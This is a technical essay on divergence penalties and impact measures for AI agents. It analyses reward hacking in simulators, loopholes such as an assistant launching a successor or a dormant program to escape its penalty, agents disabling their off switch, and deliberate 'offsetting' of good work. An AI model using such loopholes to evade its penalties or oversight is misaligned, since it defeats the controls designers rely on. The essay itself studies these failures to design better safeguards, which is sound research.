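*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the value of a variable from the mechanism that sets it. When the assistant writes a successor, it sets a value, the text of the ticket program, though it may seem to add a new mechanism to the world. The company's server ran whatever program it found in a certain folder long before the assistant arrived, and it would run the clerk's program by the same rule. Given the text and the tickets, the probability of each reply is the same whoever wrote the text.

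The argument doesn't depend on how capable the successor is. If the assistant trains a new model, the model's weights are a value that the training procedure produces from its data and settings. If the assistant persuades a colleague to run the program, the message is a value, and the colleague would have reacted the same way to the same message from the clerk.

The program's 1,000 replies therefore add nothing to the 6.9 nats for launching it, even if the clerk would never have written any of them. The replies are unusual because the program's text is unusual, and the penalty on outputs already includes that.

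### Counting the consequences alone

Designers might decide to ignore the outputs and count only the descendants, since the consequences are what people care about. This can lower the penalty but never raise it. By the data-processing inequality, which van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, set out in a general form, passing two distributions through the same random process cannot increase the divergence between them:

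$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\pi(D)\,\|\,P_0(D)\big)\le\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Suppose an observer sees the refunds come in one after another but not the program that issues them. The clerk refunds 10% of tickets by hand, and one time in 20,000 launches a program that refunds everyone. The first four refunds in a row amount to 8.8 nats. By then, the chance under the base policy that the program is running is one in three, so further refunds are no longer very surprising. The other 996 of the 1,000 refunds add only 1.1 nats, for a total of 9.9.

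If the assistant refunds all 1,000 customers by hand, its outputs diverge by 2,303 nats, but the refunds diverge by only 9.9 because they look the same however they are made. Counting only the refunds removes the advantage of delegating, but only by lowering the penalty for the manual route to match. Likewise, an unusual writing style that adds 500 nats when designers count outputs adds nothing when they count customers' decisions, provided that customers decide as they would have anyway.

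Choosing a different divergence doesn't help. Van Erven and Harremoës prove the inequality for a whole family of divergences, which includes KL divergence and the logarithm of the largest ratio between two probabilities, the quantity a quantilizer limits. They also show that if one distribution is the other restricted to some event, every divergence in the family equals the negative logarithm of the event's probability. An assistant that always launches one of the clerk's programs has the clerk's distribution restricted to the days when the clerk launches one, so its penalty is 6.9 nats under every divergence in the family.

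### Three references for a descendant

*Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives the same cancellation on the condition that both distributions use the environment's true dynamics. Designers can use something else for the reference. For any descendant, they can compare its behavior with its actual mechanism, a norm they substitute, or how it would have turned out under the base policy.

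The extra term is zero for the program, for a customer who withdraws a complaint after a helpful reply, and for a supervisor who sees an empty inbox and moves two clerks to another team. It is also zero for a colleague whom the assistant has talked into running the program. The rule therefore passes the spread test and fails the leak test, just as a penalty on outputs does.

**A substituted norm.** Designers could require the program to answer each ticket as the clerk would. Wildberger, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interventional Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, give the formula, although they developed it to measure errors in causal models. With $X_i$ for a counted descendant, $\mathrm{pa}_i$ for its direct causes and $N$ for the norm, the penalty becomes

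$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\sum_i\mathbb{E}_\pi\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(X_i\mid\mathrm{pa}_i)\,\|\,N(X_i\mid\mathrm{pa}_i)\big).$$

If the program's replies each differ from the clerk's by half a nat, they now add 500 nats, as they would if the assistant wrote them itself. A program that refunds everyone adds 2,303 nats. This closes the loophole for this successor without anyone having to describe how the world should look on Friday.

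But the norm also penalizes some programs that do no harm. A program that always sends the same sensible reply, which the clerk would choose for one ticket in 100, incurs 4.6 nats per ticket, or about 4,600 in all, only because it never varies its reply. The norm also means that the base policy, which is the trusted behavior, no longer has the lowest penalty. A perfect copy of the clerk launches a program one time in 1,000, and the replies from those programs bring its expected penalty to about 0.6 nats. An assistant that otherwise copies the clerk but never launches a program has a penalty of only 0.001 nats.

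Designers also need a separate norm for every other mechanism they count, because a norm for answering tickets doesn't apply to a supervisor. Suppose their norm is that a supervisor should leave staffing alone 95% of the time. The supervisor's decision to move the two clerks then adds 3.0 nats to the assistant's penalty, even though the company wanted its staff free for other work. If the norm is instead that a supervisor should react to an empty inbox as supervisors usually do, it matches the actual mechanism and the term is zero again.

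**The outcome under the base policy.** Designers could instead compare how the inbox, the refunds and the staffing turned out with how they would have turned out if the assistant had behaved like the clerk. This compares outcomes rather than each descendant's response to what it received. It is an impact measure whose baseline is the world that the base policy would have produced. If the clerk's way of working closes 600 tickets and the program closes all 1,000, the gap is 400. The gap was 800 when the baseline was a world without the assistant, in which colleagues cleared 200.

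The penalty now also counts the supervisor's decision. In the clerk's world, the inbox still holds 400 tickets and nobody changes teams, so moving two clerks creates a gap of two, even though the supervisor was reacting normally to an empty inbox.

The size of the penalty also depends heavily on the deviation measure. If designers compare the two distributions of outcomes by KL divergence, the penalty can't exceed the one on outputs, because of the data-processing inequality. To penalize the refund program more than that, they need to measure the size of its effects, such as the number of extra refunds.

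| What the assistant does | Outputs, with or without actual mechanisms (nats) | With the clerk as norm for the program's replies (nats) | Divergence of refunds from the base-policy world (nats) | Expected extra refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the clerk, rare programs included | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers by hand in an unusual style | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Launches a program that writes in that style | 6.9 | 507 | 0 | 0 |
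| Launches a program that refunds everyone | 9.9 | 2,312 | 9.9 | 900 |
| Refunds everyone by hand | 2,303 | 2,303 | 9.9 | 900 |

The table assumes that the unusual style leaves the refund rate at the clerk's 10%. Only the norm and the count of extra refunds penalize the refund program heavily, because the norm treats the program's replies like the assistant's own and the count includes extra refunds regardless of how they came about.

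### Premise 3, amended

Premise 3 said that a penalty on all descendants needs a baseline for the world. It should say this instead:

If a divergence penalty scores the descendants of an agent's outputs using the mechanisms that actually produce them, including them adds nothing to the penalty on outputs. To change that, designers must either supply a norm for each mechanism they count or compare outcomes with those the base policy would have produced. Only the second option needs a baseline for the world.

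The simplest way of extending the penalty downstream leaves it unchanged. A designer gets an impact measure only by making two further decisions, to compare outcomes and to measure their size, whereas the original premise suggested that extending the penalty would produce one whether or not the designer wanted it. The amended premise also allows for norms, so the dilemma depends more heavily on premise 5, that no rule for counting only some descendants is stable.

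The data-processing inequality also has a more encouraging side. Because no descendant can diverge by more than the outputs do, an ordinary divergence penalty already limits impact relative to the world the base policy would have produced. It does this for every feature of the world at once, and without a model of the world. For small divergences, Pinsker's inequality, which van Erven and Harremoës also state, turns the limit into a size. If a feature $f$ can vary over a range of at most $M$, then

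$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi f-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}f\big|\le M\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

If the total divergence is 0.02 nats, the assistant can change the expected number of refunds among 1,000 tickets by at most 100, by any route, including through successors. At 2 nats, the formula allows a change of 1,000, so it no longer limits refunds. Above 2 nats, only the bounds on rare events still protect the company.

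The limit applies to the total divergence over the whole task. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove in *Correlated Proxies* that penalizing the average divergence per step gives no such protection, for a broad class of divergences and however designers scale the penalty. For any such penalty, they construct a task in which a policy scores better than the base policy on the penalized objective but worse by the designers' true standard. In their construction, the base policy has a small chance at each step of permanently leaving a good state, and the harmful policy doubles that chance. If the chances are 1% and 2%, the divergence in that state is about 0.004 nats per step, but after 50 steps the chance of having left is 64% instead of 40%. The expected total divergence is about 0.12 nats, just enough to allow a shift of that size, so the theorem is consistent with the data-processing inequality.

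The limit also concerns probabilities, not what would have happened to a particular customer. If the assistant and the clerk each independently refund 10% of tickets at random, their divergence is zero, but they treat about 180 of the 1,000 customers differently. An impact measure that compares the actual day with one specific alternative day would penalize a perfect copy of the clerk for those differences, while one that compares the distributions of outcomes would not.

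### When the cancellation fails

The terms cancel only if descendants respond to the agent's outputs and not to its policy, but people sometimes respond to the policy. Kenton and colleagues call a system an agent if it would choose a different policy once its actions had different effects, and customers are agents in this sense. If customers learn from the assistant's earlier replies that it is generous, the terms still cancel, because those replies are among the outputs. But suppose the company announces that an AI now answers the tickets, and half the customers ask for a human after a reply instead of the usual 10%. Each customer then adds 0.51 nats to the divergence, or about 511 in total, even if the assistant writes exactly what the clerk would have written.

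This extra term does not close the loophole, because it penalizes the assistant for its reputation rather than for its successor. Kenton and colleagues note that a trained policy usually stops adapting once its developers freeze it, although the training process that produced it would have adapted. A frozen program on a server is therefore one of the descendants least likely to add to the penalty.

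A second condition is full support, which means that the base policy gives some probability to everything the agent might do. If the clerk would never launch a program, launching one already has an infinite penalty, and its descendants can't add to it. The condition is harder to meet with norms. No clerk answers a ticket in a fifth of a second, so if designers count the time of each reply and use the clerk as the norm, every program incurs an infinite penalty, however good its answers are. The designers would have to leave timing out, and the penalty would then miss any harm that comes from speed.

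Designers who calculate the terms for descendants also need a correct causal model. Suppose the clerk launches programs only on days when a failed delivery makes everyone send the same complaint. On those days, 5% of customers complain again after the program replies. The assistant launches the same program on ordinary days, when 30% complain again. If the designers' model leaves out the failed delivery, the customers seem to have changed their behavior, which adds about 324 nats to the assistant's penalty. Wildberger and colleagues rule out such hidden causes by assumption, and require them to stay fixed within each setting they compare.

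Comparing outcomes can go wrong in a related way when designers treat last year's records as what the base policy would have produced. Suppose that since then the number of tickets has doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 because of a price rise, and the refund rate has doubled from 10% to 20% because of the assistant. Refunds have risen from 100 to 400. Changing the refund rate first attributes 100 of the extra 300 refunds to the assistant, while changing the number of tickets first attributes 200. Budhathoki and colleagues point out that the change in a single downstream variable no longer divides neatly into one term per mechanism, and they average over all possible orders, which here assigns 150 to the assistant. A correct baseline would have the clerk answer this year's 2,000 tickets and give 200 refunds, so the assistant's impact is 200.

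## Penalizing the states the agent brings about

To compare an agent's outcomes with the base policy's, designers have to estimate both and the gap between them. Laidlaw and colleagues built and tested a method that runs the agent and the base policy in the same simulated environment, records the states each one reaches, and penalizes the agent for reaching a different mix. They compare states because small changes in behavior can add up over many steps. For example, a controller that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin than usual stays close to its base policy at every dose, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range.

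### The guarantee

The mix of states and actions that a policy visits is its occupancy measure:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1\{s_t=s,\;a_t=a\}\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. At $\gamma=0.99$ the first step has 1% of the weight and the first 100 steps together have 63%. Summing the occupancy over actions gives the state occupancy $\nu_\pi(s)$, which records the states but not the agent's actions.

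Laidlaw and colleagues assume that designers can't write down the true reward $R$ and use a proxy $\tilde R$ instead. The proxy has a correlation of $r>0$ with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits, but can be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. For example, closing tickets correlates with helping customers when a clerk does it, but not when a program refunds everyone without reading their tickets. They call it reward hacking when an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

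Write $J(\pi,R)$ for a policy's average discounted reward, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy. Their Theorem 5.1 is

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_0})}\right).$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_0}-1$ over the states the agent visits. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. A state that the agent visits 1,000 times as often as the base policy therefore adds 999 to the chi-squared average and 6.9 to the KL average, before weighting by how often the agent visits it.

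Suppose $r=0.8$, so that $\sqrt{1-r^2}=0.6$. An agent that raises the proxy by one standard deviation with a $\chi^2$ of 1 must raise the true reward by at least half a standard deviation. If the same gain takes a $\chi^2$ of 4, the true reward could fall by a quarter of a standard deviation. Multiplying the right-hand side by constants gives the objective for training:

$$\text{maximize}\quad J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_0})},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

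The theorem covers only policies that never do anything the base policy never does. It also doesn't guarantee an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks in which some policy beats the base policy on both rewards, but no policy makes the lower bound positive.

### Estimating the divergence

Nobody can calculate an occupancy measure exactly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to tell the agent's states and actions from the base policy's. Its output $d(s,a)$ minimizes

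$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[\ln(1+e^{-d})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_0}}\big[\ln(1+e^{d})\big],$$

and the exact minimum is $d=\ln(\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_0})$, the quantity that both divergences need. Each round of training collects fresh runs from both policies, updates the discriminator, subtracts a multiple of $e^{d}$ from the proxy reward at each step (or of $d$, for KL), and then updates the agent on the adjusted reward. The method is called Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization, or ORPO.

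Running the base policy again gives designers a baseline for the world, so they don't need a theory of how the world should have gone. This is easy in a simulator, but a company can't run the same Friday once with the clerk and again with the assistant.

### What the experiments found

Laidlaw and colleagues used five environments, each with a proxy that agents were known to exploit:

- In a traffic simulator the agent controls a few cars among simulated human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is a short commute. An agent trained on the proxy alone parks on the on-ramp forever, so that traffic on the highway can speed past.
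- In the glucose simulator the agent doses insulin, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- In the pandemic simulator the agent sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- In a small gridworld a robot waters tomatoes, and standing in one square makes every tomato look watered.
- A chatbot is trained on the scores of a small reward model, while a much larger one supplies the true reward.

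The experiments covered penalties on action distributions, state occupancy and state-action occupancy, each using KL and $\chi^2$ divergence, over a range of weights and with five random seeds per setting. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) at the best weight for each penalty, with glucose and traffic rewards in thousands.

| Penalty | Glucose | Pandemic | Traffic | Tomatoes |
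|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 | 2.35 |
| Actions, KL | −73.4 | −12.20 | −1.33 | 6.33 |
| Actions, $\chi^2$ | −74.8 | −12.29 | −1.29 | 6.24 |
| States, KL | −58.4 | −10.24 | −1.34 | 7.07 |
| States, $\chi^2$ | −54.7 | −10.68 | −2.18 | 9.07 |
| States and actions, KL | −48.9 | −11.73 | −1.25 | 6.86 |
| States and actions, $\chi^2$ | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 | 9.17 |
| Base policy itself | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 | 5.86 |
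| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | −0.93 | 8.54 |

The result is clearest for glucose, where penalties on actions prevented the disaster but left the patient no better off than the base policy did. The $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions closed about 86% of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, penalties on actions again achieved almost nothing, while the best penalty on states closed about a fifth of the gap.

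Traffic is the exception, because there the $\chi^2$ penalty on states alone did barely better than the base policy and clearly worse than either penalty on actions. The KL version reached a good median, but its standard deviation was 22.6 thousand, about what one hacked run in five would produce. The guarantee carries over to states alone only if the reward doesn't depend on the action. That condition may well have failed, since a retest by Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, lists acceleration as part of both traffic rewards. A penalty on states can also miss differences in actions completely. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives the extreme case, in which the next state doesn't depend on the action, so all policies have the same state occupancy however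 differently they act.

The results overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best weights using the true reward, which designers wouldn't have. The range of good weights can be narrow. In traffic, the KL penalty on states and actions gave −53.39 at one weight and −1.25 at twice that weight. Too much weight also did harm. In the glucose simulator, 40 times the best weight gave −118.5, far below the base policy's −72.6, although an exact penalty that heavy should have kept the agent close to the base policy. Errors in the estimated divergence or unstable training probably caused this.

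### Why the state penalty did better

These results are consistent with the data-processing inequality, because that inequality concerns the total divergence of the outputs. The action penalty in these experiments is a discounted average per step,

$$\bar A=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

so the discounted total is $\bar A/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 times as much at $\gamma=0.99$, the value used in all four environments in the table.

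The occupancy divergence can't exceed this total. *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023) has a short proof. First, the chain rule splits the divergence between occupancy measures into a part for states and a part for actions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_0})=\mathrm{KL}(\nu_\pi\|\nu_{\pi_0})+\bar A.$$

Next, every state the agent visits is either a starting state, which both policies draw from the same distribution $\rho$, or the result of an earlier state and action passing through the environment's dynamics $P$:

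$$\nu_\pi=(1-\gamma)\,\rho+\gamma P\mu_\pi.$$

The shared starting states add no divergence, and the dynamics can't increase it, so $\mathrm{KL}(\nu_\pi\|\nu_{\pi_0})\le\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_0})$. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) proves the same step. Substituting it into the first equation gives

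$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_0})\le\frac{\bar A}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the construction behind Theorem A.5 of Laidlaw and colleagues, the harmful policy doubles a 1% chance of permanently leaving a good state. Within the part of the task where the policies differ, this reduces the share of time spent in the good state from 50% to 33%. The average action divergence is 0.0013 nats, the occupancy divergence is 0.058 and the discounted total is 0.131. The occupancy divergence is about 44 times the average and less than half the total.

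The theorem rules out a single scaling of the average that guarantees an improvement in true reward for every task, because Laidlaw and colleagues choose the task's discount factor based on the scaling. If designers know the discount factor in advance and the two standardized rewards are bounded, Pinsker's inequality and the $1/(1-\gamma)$ bound together give a guarantee like Theorem 5.1, with a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\bar A/(1-\gamma)}$. At $\gamma=0.99$, this penalty is ten times as strict as one based on the average alone.

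A missing factor of 10 or 100 doesn't explain the glucose result, though. Laidlaw and colleagues tried weights for the KL penalty on actions that differed by a factor of 20,000, and none produced a policy that beat the base policy. A more plausible explanation is that the occupancy penalty, which applies to states, allows the many changes in dosing that leave the patient's blood sugar about where the base policy would have left it. A penalty on actions restricts these harmless changes much as it restricts harmful ones, so the agent has less room to improve.

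### Chatbots and longer tasks

For a chatbot that gives one reply to one prompt, the two kinds of penalty are identical. The prompt is the state, the reply is the action, and prompts come from the same distribution whichever model answers, so all the divergence is in the replies. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as the common way to model such training. Laidlaw and colleagues could therefore compare only the two divergences here, $\chi^2$ and KL. The $\chi^2$ penalty reached a median score of 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, against 16.37 for the base policy. However, one of the five KL runs won only 12% of comparisons with the base policy, while all five $\chi^2$ runs won between 52% and 54%.

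They also prove that the KL versions agree, apart from a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, when each token counts as a separate action. The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic and that only one sequence of actions leads to each state. Both conditions hold when the state is the text written so far. They expect the two penalties to differ once developers train agents over many turns, because tools and users reply unpredictably.

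With KL divergence, whether the state penalty is just a multiple of the action penalty depends on what counts as the state. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) defines a language agent's next state as a simple combination of the previous state, the agent's action and the environment's response, so the state is effectively a full transcript. Each transcript has only one history, and the probabilities of the tools' and users' responses cancel even when those responses are random. The occupancy divergence is therefore exactly $\bar A/(1-\gamma)$, where $\bar A$ is the average action penalty. The two penalties are no longer proportional if the state merges different histories, as a blood sugar reading or a count of open tickets does. They also aren't proportional under $\chi^2$, because ratios multiply from step to step while the average action penalty adds.

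### Later tests

Liu and colleagues retested ORPO in the same five environments and found that its discriminator was undertrained because it received only a few updates per round. The resulting agents still visited states and actions that the base policy never visited. Training the discriminator for longer halved the time agents spent on these states and actions in the traffic environment and cut it by a factor of eight in the tomato gridworld. In the pandemic simulator, the original version scored −1.04 and the better-trained version scored 1.18, on a scale where the base policy scores zero.

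Their own method trains the agent against the worst reward that still has correlation $r$ with the proxy. The resulting objective is much like that of Laidlaw and colleagues. In the traffic simulator, the method reduced the time the agent spent on states and actions the base policy had not visited to zero. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, they detected no such visits under any method. They warn that the discriminator may miss rare events outside the base policy's range, which is a serious weakness if the rare event is the launch of a successor. Their error bound for the estimated ratios shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

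Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) report a more pessimistic result in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. Their method, which has no divergence penalty, forecasts how learning from each new experience would change the agent and discards experiences that would lower the agent's score by its current standards. They tested an occupancy penalty as a comparison. In each of four gridworlds, they trained a frozen policy (safe, and used as the reference), a hacking policy, and an intended policy that learned from the true reward. They then looked for a penalty weight $\lambda$ at which the intended policy scored above both of the others.

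Suppose that in the ticket example the frozen policy closes 600 tickets, the intended one 800 and the hacking one 1,000, with divergences of 0, 5 and 9.9 nats. The intended policy beats the frozen one only if $\lambda$ is below 200/5, or 40, and beats the hacking one only if $\lambda$ is above 200/4.9, or about 40.8, so no weight makes it score highest. If the intended policy diverged by only 4 nats, any weight between 34 and 50 would work.

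Opryshko and colleagues ran this test with ten seeds per gridworld, two divergences and two ways of turning the learned values into policies. When they gave better-valued actions smoothly higher probabilities, no weight worked for any seed in three of the four gridworlds, while in the fourth some weight worked for every seed. When the policies instead took the best-valued action 95% of the time and otherwise acted at random, the results were more mixed:

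| Gridworld | Seeds with no workable weight, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Seeds with no workable weight, KL |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Tomato Watering | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

These failures don't contradict Theorem 5.1, which guarantees at most an improvement over the base policy, and some fourth policy might have achieved one. The results also depend heavily on the base policy. In their own tomato gridworld, Laidlaw and colleagues used a policy trained on the true reward that acted at random 10% of the time, so a much better policy was close to it. Opryshko and colleagues used a policy trained on a version of the task that gave it no opportunity to cheat. Occupancy penalties and output penalties both work best when the base policy already does nearly the right thing.

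### An impact measure, with limits

The penalty on state occupancy is an impact measure. Its baseline is the world as the base policy would have left it, and its deviation measure is the divergence between two distributions of states. By the chain rule above, the KL penalty on states and actions is the sum of this impact measure and an ordinary divergence penalty, averaged per step.

A divergence measures deviation, so it depends on how rare a state is under the base policy but not on how bad or how large the change is. If the clerk's days under that policy end with an emptied refund account as often as with the tickets sorted by color, making either outcome certain incurs the same penalty.

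None of the agents in these experiments could create a successor. They drove cars, dosed insulin, set lockdown rules, wrote single replies, or moved around small grids, and Opryshko and colleagues added three simulated robots. The closest case is the car parked on the on-ramp, which changes what every human driver behind it does. We therefore have to work out from the mathematics whether the penalty would apply to a successor.

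The clerk has a 1 in 20,000 chance of launching the program that refunds everyone. If the assistant launches it at the first step and then behaves as the clerk would after a launch, the average action penalty at $\gamma=0.99$ is 0.1 nats. If every later state shows that the program is running, the state occupancy penalty is 9.8 nats. An occupancy penalty is therefore large for a successor that a per-step average barely penalizes. But it adds nothing to the total penalty on outputs, which was already 9.9 nats. The $\chi^2$ version is stricter, since $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is about 141 for this launch and 32 for one of the clerk's usual programs, but a penalty on outputs could use $\chi^2$ too.

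The successor can also avoid most of the penalty by waiting. Suppose the recorded state covers only tickets and refunds, and the successor stays dormant for 1,000 steps. The remaining steps then have 0.004% of the weight, and the KL penalty on states falls to about 0.0004 nats. Recording every program on the server would let the penalty cover the dormant successor, but only if the designers know to include those programs in the recorded state.

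During training, the discriminator learns only from states that the agent has already reached, so the penalty can't respond to a harmful successor until that successor has run at least once, if only in simulation. Laidlaw and colleagues also capped the discriminator's contribution to the reward, at values from 0.1 in the pandemic simulator to ten billion in the glucose one, because training broke down without a cap. The agent would still benefit from launching a successor that adds more reward than the capped penalty can remove.

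Which of the two tests for a stable position the penalty fails also depends on how much the state records. If the state records everything that happens, the KL penalty equals the discounted total for the agent's outputs, so it fails the leak test as that total does. If the state is a summary, such as the number of refunds, delegation loses its advantage, but the penalty fails the spread test if the summary includes staffing. If supervisors move clerks to another team on 1% of days in the clerk's world but on every day after the assistant clears the inbox, that reaction alone can add up to 4.6 nats.

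## What a world-level baseline brings with it: offsetting, interference and ripple effects

If a supervisor sees an empty inbox and moves two clerks, a penalty on outcomes can count the move against the assistant, even though the supervisor was responding to good work. According to premise 4, any world-level baseline rewards agents for undoing their own effects, penalizes them for ripple effects that no action can avoid, and leaves designers to choose arbitrarily among several candidate baselines. How serious each problem is depends on the baseline.

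### Four baselines

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract an impact penalty from the task reward at every step and compare three baselines. Designers who trust a base policy can add a fourth. As before, $s^b_t$ is the baseline state at time $t$ and $T_\varnothing$ is one step in which the agent does nothing. $T_{\pi_0}$ is one step in which the base policy acts.

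| Baseline | State at time $t$ | The world it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | $s_0$ | As it was when the agent started |
| Inaction | $T_\varnothing^t(s_0)$ | As it would be if the agent had never acted |
| Stepwise inaction | $T_\varnothing(s_{t-1})$ | As it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action |
| Base policy | $T_{\pi_0}^t(s_0)$ | As it would be if the base policy had acted from the start |

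Most research on side effects compares the agent with one that does nothing, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes. Stepwise inaction remains a popular baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it because it penalizes each action only once and does not penalize doing nothing.

### Sushi and vases

Krakovna and colleagues tested their three baselines in small gridworlds using three deviation measures. Unreachability is the difficulty of getting from the current state to the baseline state. Relative reachability is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state. Attainable utility is the average change in how well the agent could do at a set of other goals.

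The first gridworld is a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can walk around the dish or knock it off the belt on the way, and both routes take the same number of steps. In the second gridworld, the belt carries a vase toward a drop that will break it, and the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off.

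| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Knocked the sushi off the belt, except under unreachability | Took the vase off and left it off |
| Inaction | Left the sushi alone | Took the vase off and, under most measures, put it back |
| Stepwise inaction | Left the sushi alone | Took the vase off and left it off |

Knocking away the sushi is interference. Nobody can restore a dish that a customer has eaten, so an agent that has to stay close to the starting state does better if the customer doesn't eat it. Under either inaction baseline, the customer eats the sushi in the comparison world too, so the agent has no reason to intervene.

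Putting the vase back is offsetting. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so under the inaction baseline an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. To remove that penalty, the agent collects its 50 points and then lets the vase break. It did not do this under measures that penalize only irreversible losses, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so isn't penalized. Stepwise inaction avoided offsetting under every measure, because one step after the rescue the comparison world also contains the intact vase.

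Krakovna and colleagues obtained these results under favorable conditions. They gave each agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, and for each penalty they chose whichever of eight weights scored best by the designers' true standard. The failures are therefore more informative than the successes, because none of the eight weights prevented them.

In another test, the agent could disable its own off switch. Under the inaction baseline, agents disabled it when relative reachability or attainable utility penalized only lost abilities. They did not disable it when the same measures also penalized gained abilities, but Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalizing gains hampers useful change.

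Nobody ran a base-policy baseline in these gridworlds, but its effects are easy to work out. If the trusted policy walks around the sushi, the result is the same as with an inaction baseline. If it rescues the vase, the comparison world contains an intact vase, so the agent has nothing to offset. If it ignores the vase, the agent benefits from offsetting, as it does with an inaction baseline.

### Getting the penalty back

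Suppose customers send the company 200 complaints a week and would keep doing so without the assistant. The assistant's replies are unexpectedly good, and complaints fall to 50. The baseline is 200 complaints, whether it is defined by the starting state or by inaction. If the penalty is one point for each complaint above or below the baseline, the assistant now loses 150 points a week. It has already earned its reward for closing the tickets. If it sends a confusing message to 150 satisfied customers and each of them complains, the weekly figure returns to 200 and the penalty disappears.

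A base-policy baseline reduces this incentive. If the clerk's way of working would have brought complaints down to 120, 70 new complaints are enough to close the gap. The assistant gains by undoing only the part of its work that was better than the clerk's, but that part is why the company wanted an assistant instead of another clerk.

A divergence over whole histories allows no such reduction in the penalty. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, writes the KL-regularized return of an episode as a sum over steps, with a penalty of $\alpha\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the action taken at each step. A single penalty can be negative, when the agent takes an action that it takes less often than the reference policy does, but the expected penalty at each step is never negative, so a later step can't lower the expected total.

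Suppose the assistant's good replies diverge from the clerk's by 5 nats, and the clerk would provoke 150 satisfied customers into complaining one week in a million. If the assistant provokes them for certain, that adds 13.8 nats and brings the total to 18.8, so restoring the old number of complaints makes the penalty nearly four times as large.

At the other extreme is a distance penalty that Naiff and Goel review. At each step it charges for the change in the distance $d_t$ between the world and the baseline, in the form $\gamma d_{t+1}-d_t$. When the discounted charges are added up, everything in the middle cancels:

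$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma d_{t+1}-d_t\big)=\gamma^T d_T-d_0.$$

The distance at the start is zero, so the penalty depends only on the final state. An assistant could keep complaints at 50 for a year, bring them back to 200 in the last week and incur no penalty.

The occupancy penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues fall in between. Suppose a state takes up 0.1% of the discounted time under the base policy, and the agent enters it at once. If the agent stays there forever, the KL penalty on states is 6.9 nats. If it leaves after 100 steps, at $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty is 3.7 nats. Leaving avoids part of the penalty for future time in the state, but doesn't undo the penalty for time already spent there. So premise 4's claim about offsetting holds for penalties that compare states, but not for a divergence that adds up over the whole history.

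### When undoing is wanted

In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (writing as Vika, 2020) argues that offsetting is sometimes what people want. A robot that goes shopping has to open the front door, and it should close the door on its way out. Under stepwise inaction, it has no reason to close the door, because once the door is open, the baseline includes an open door.

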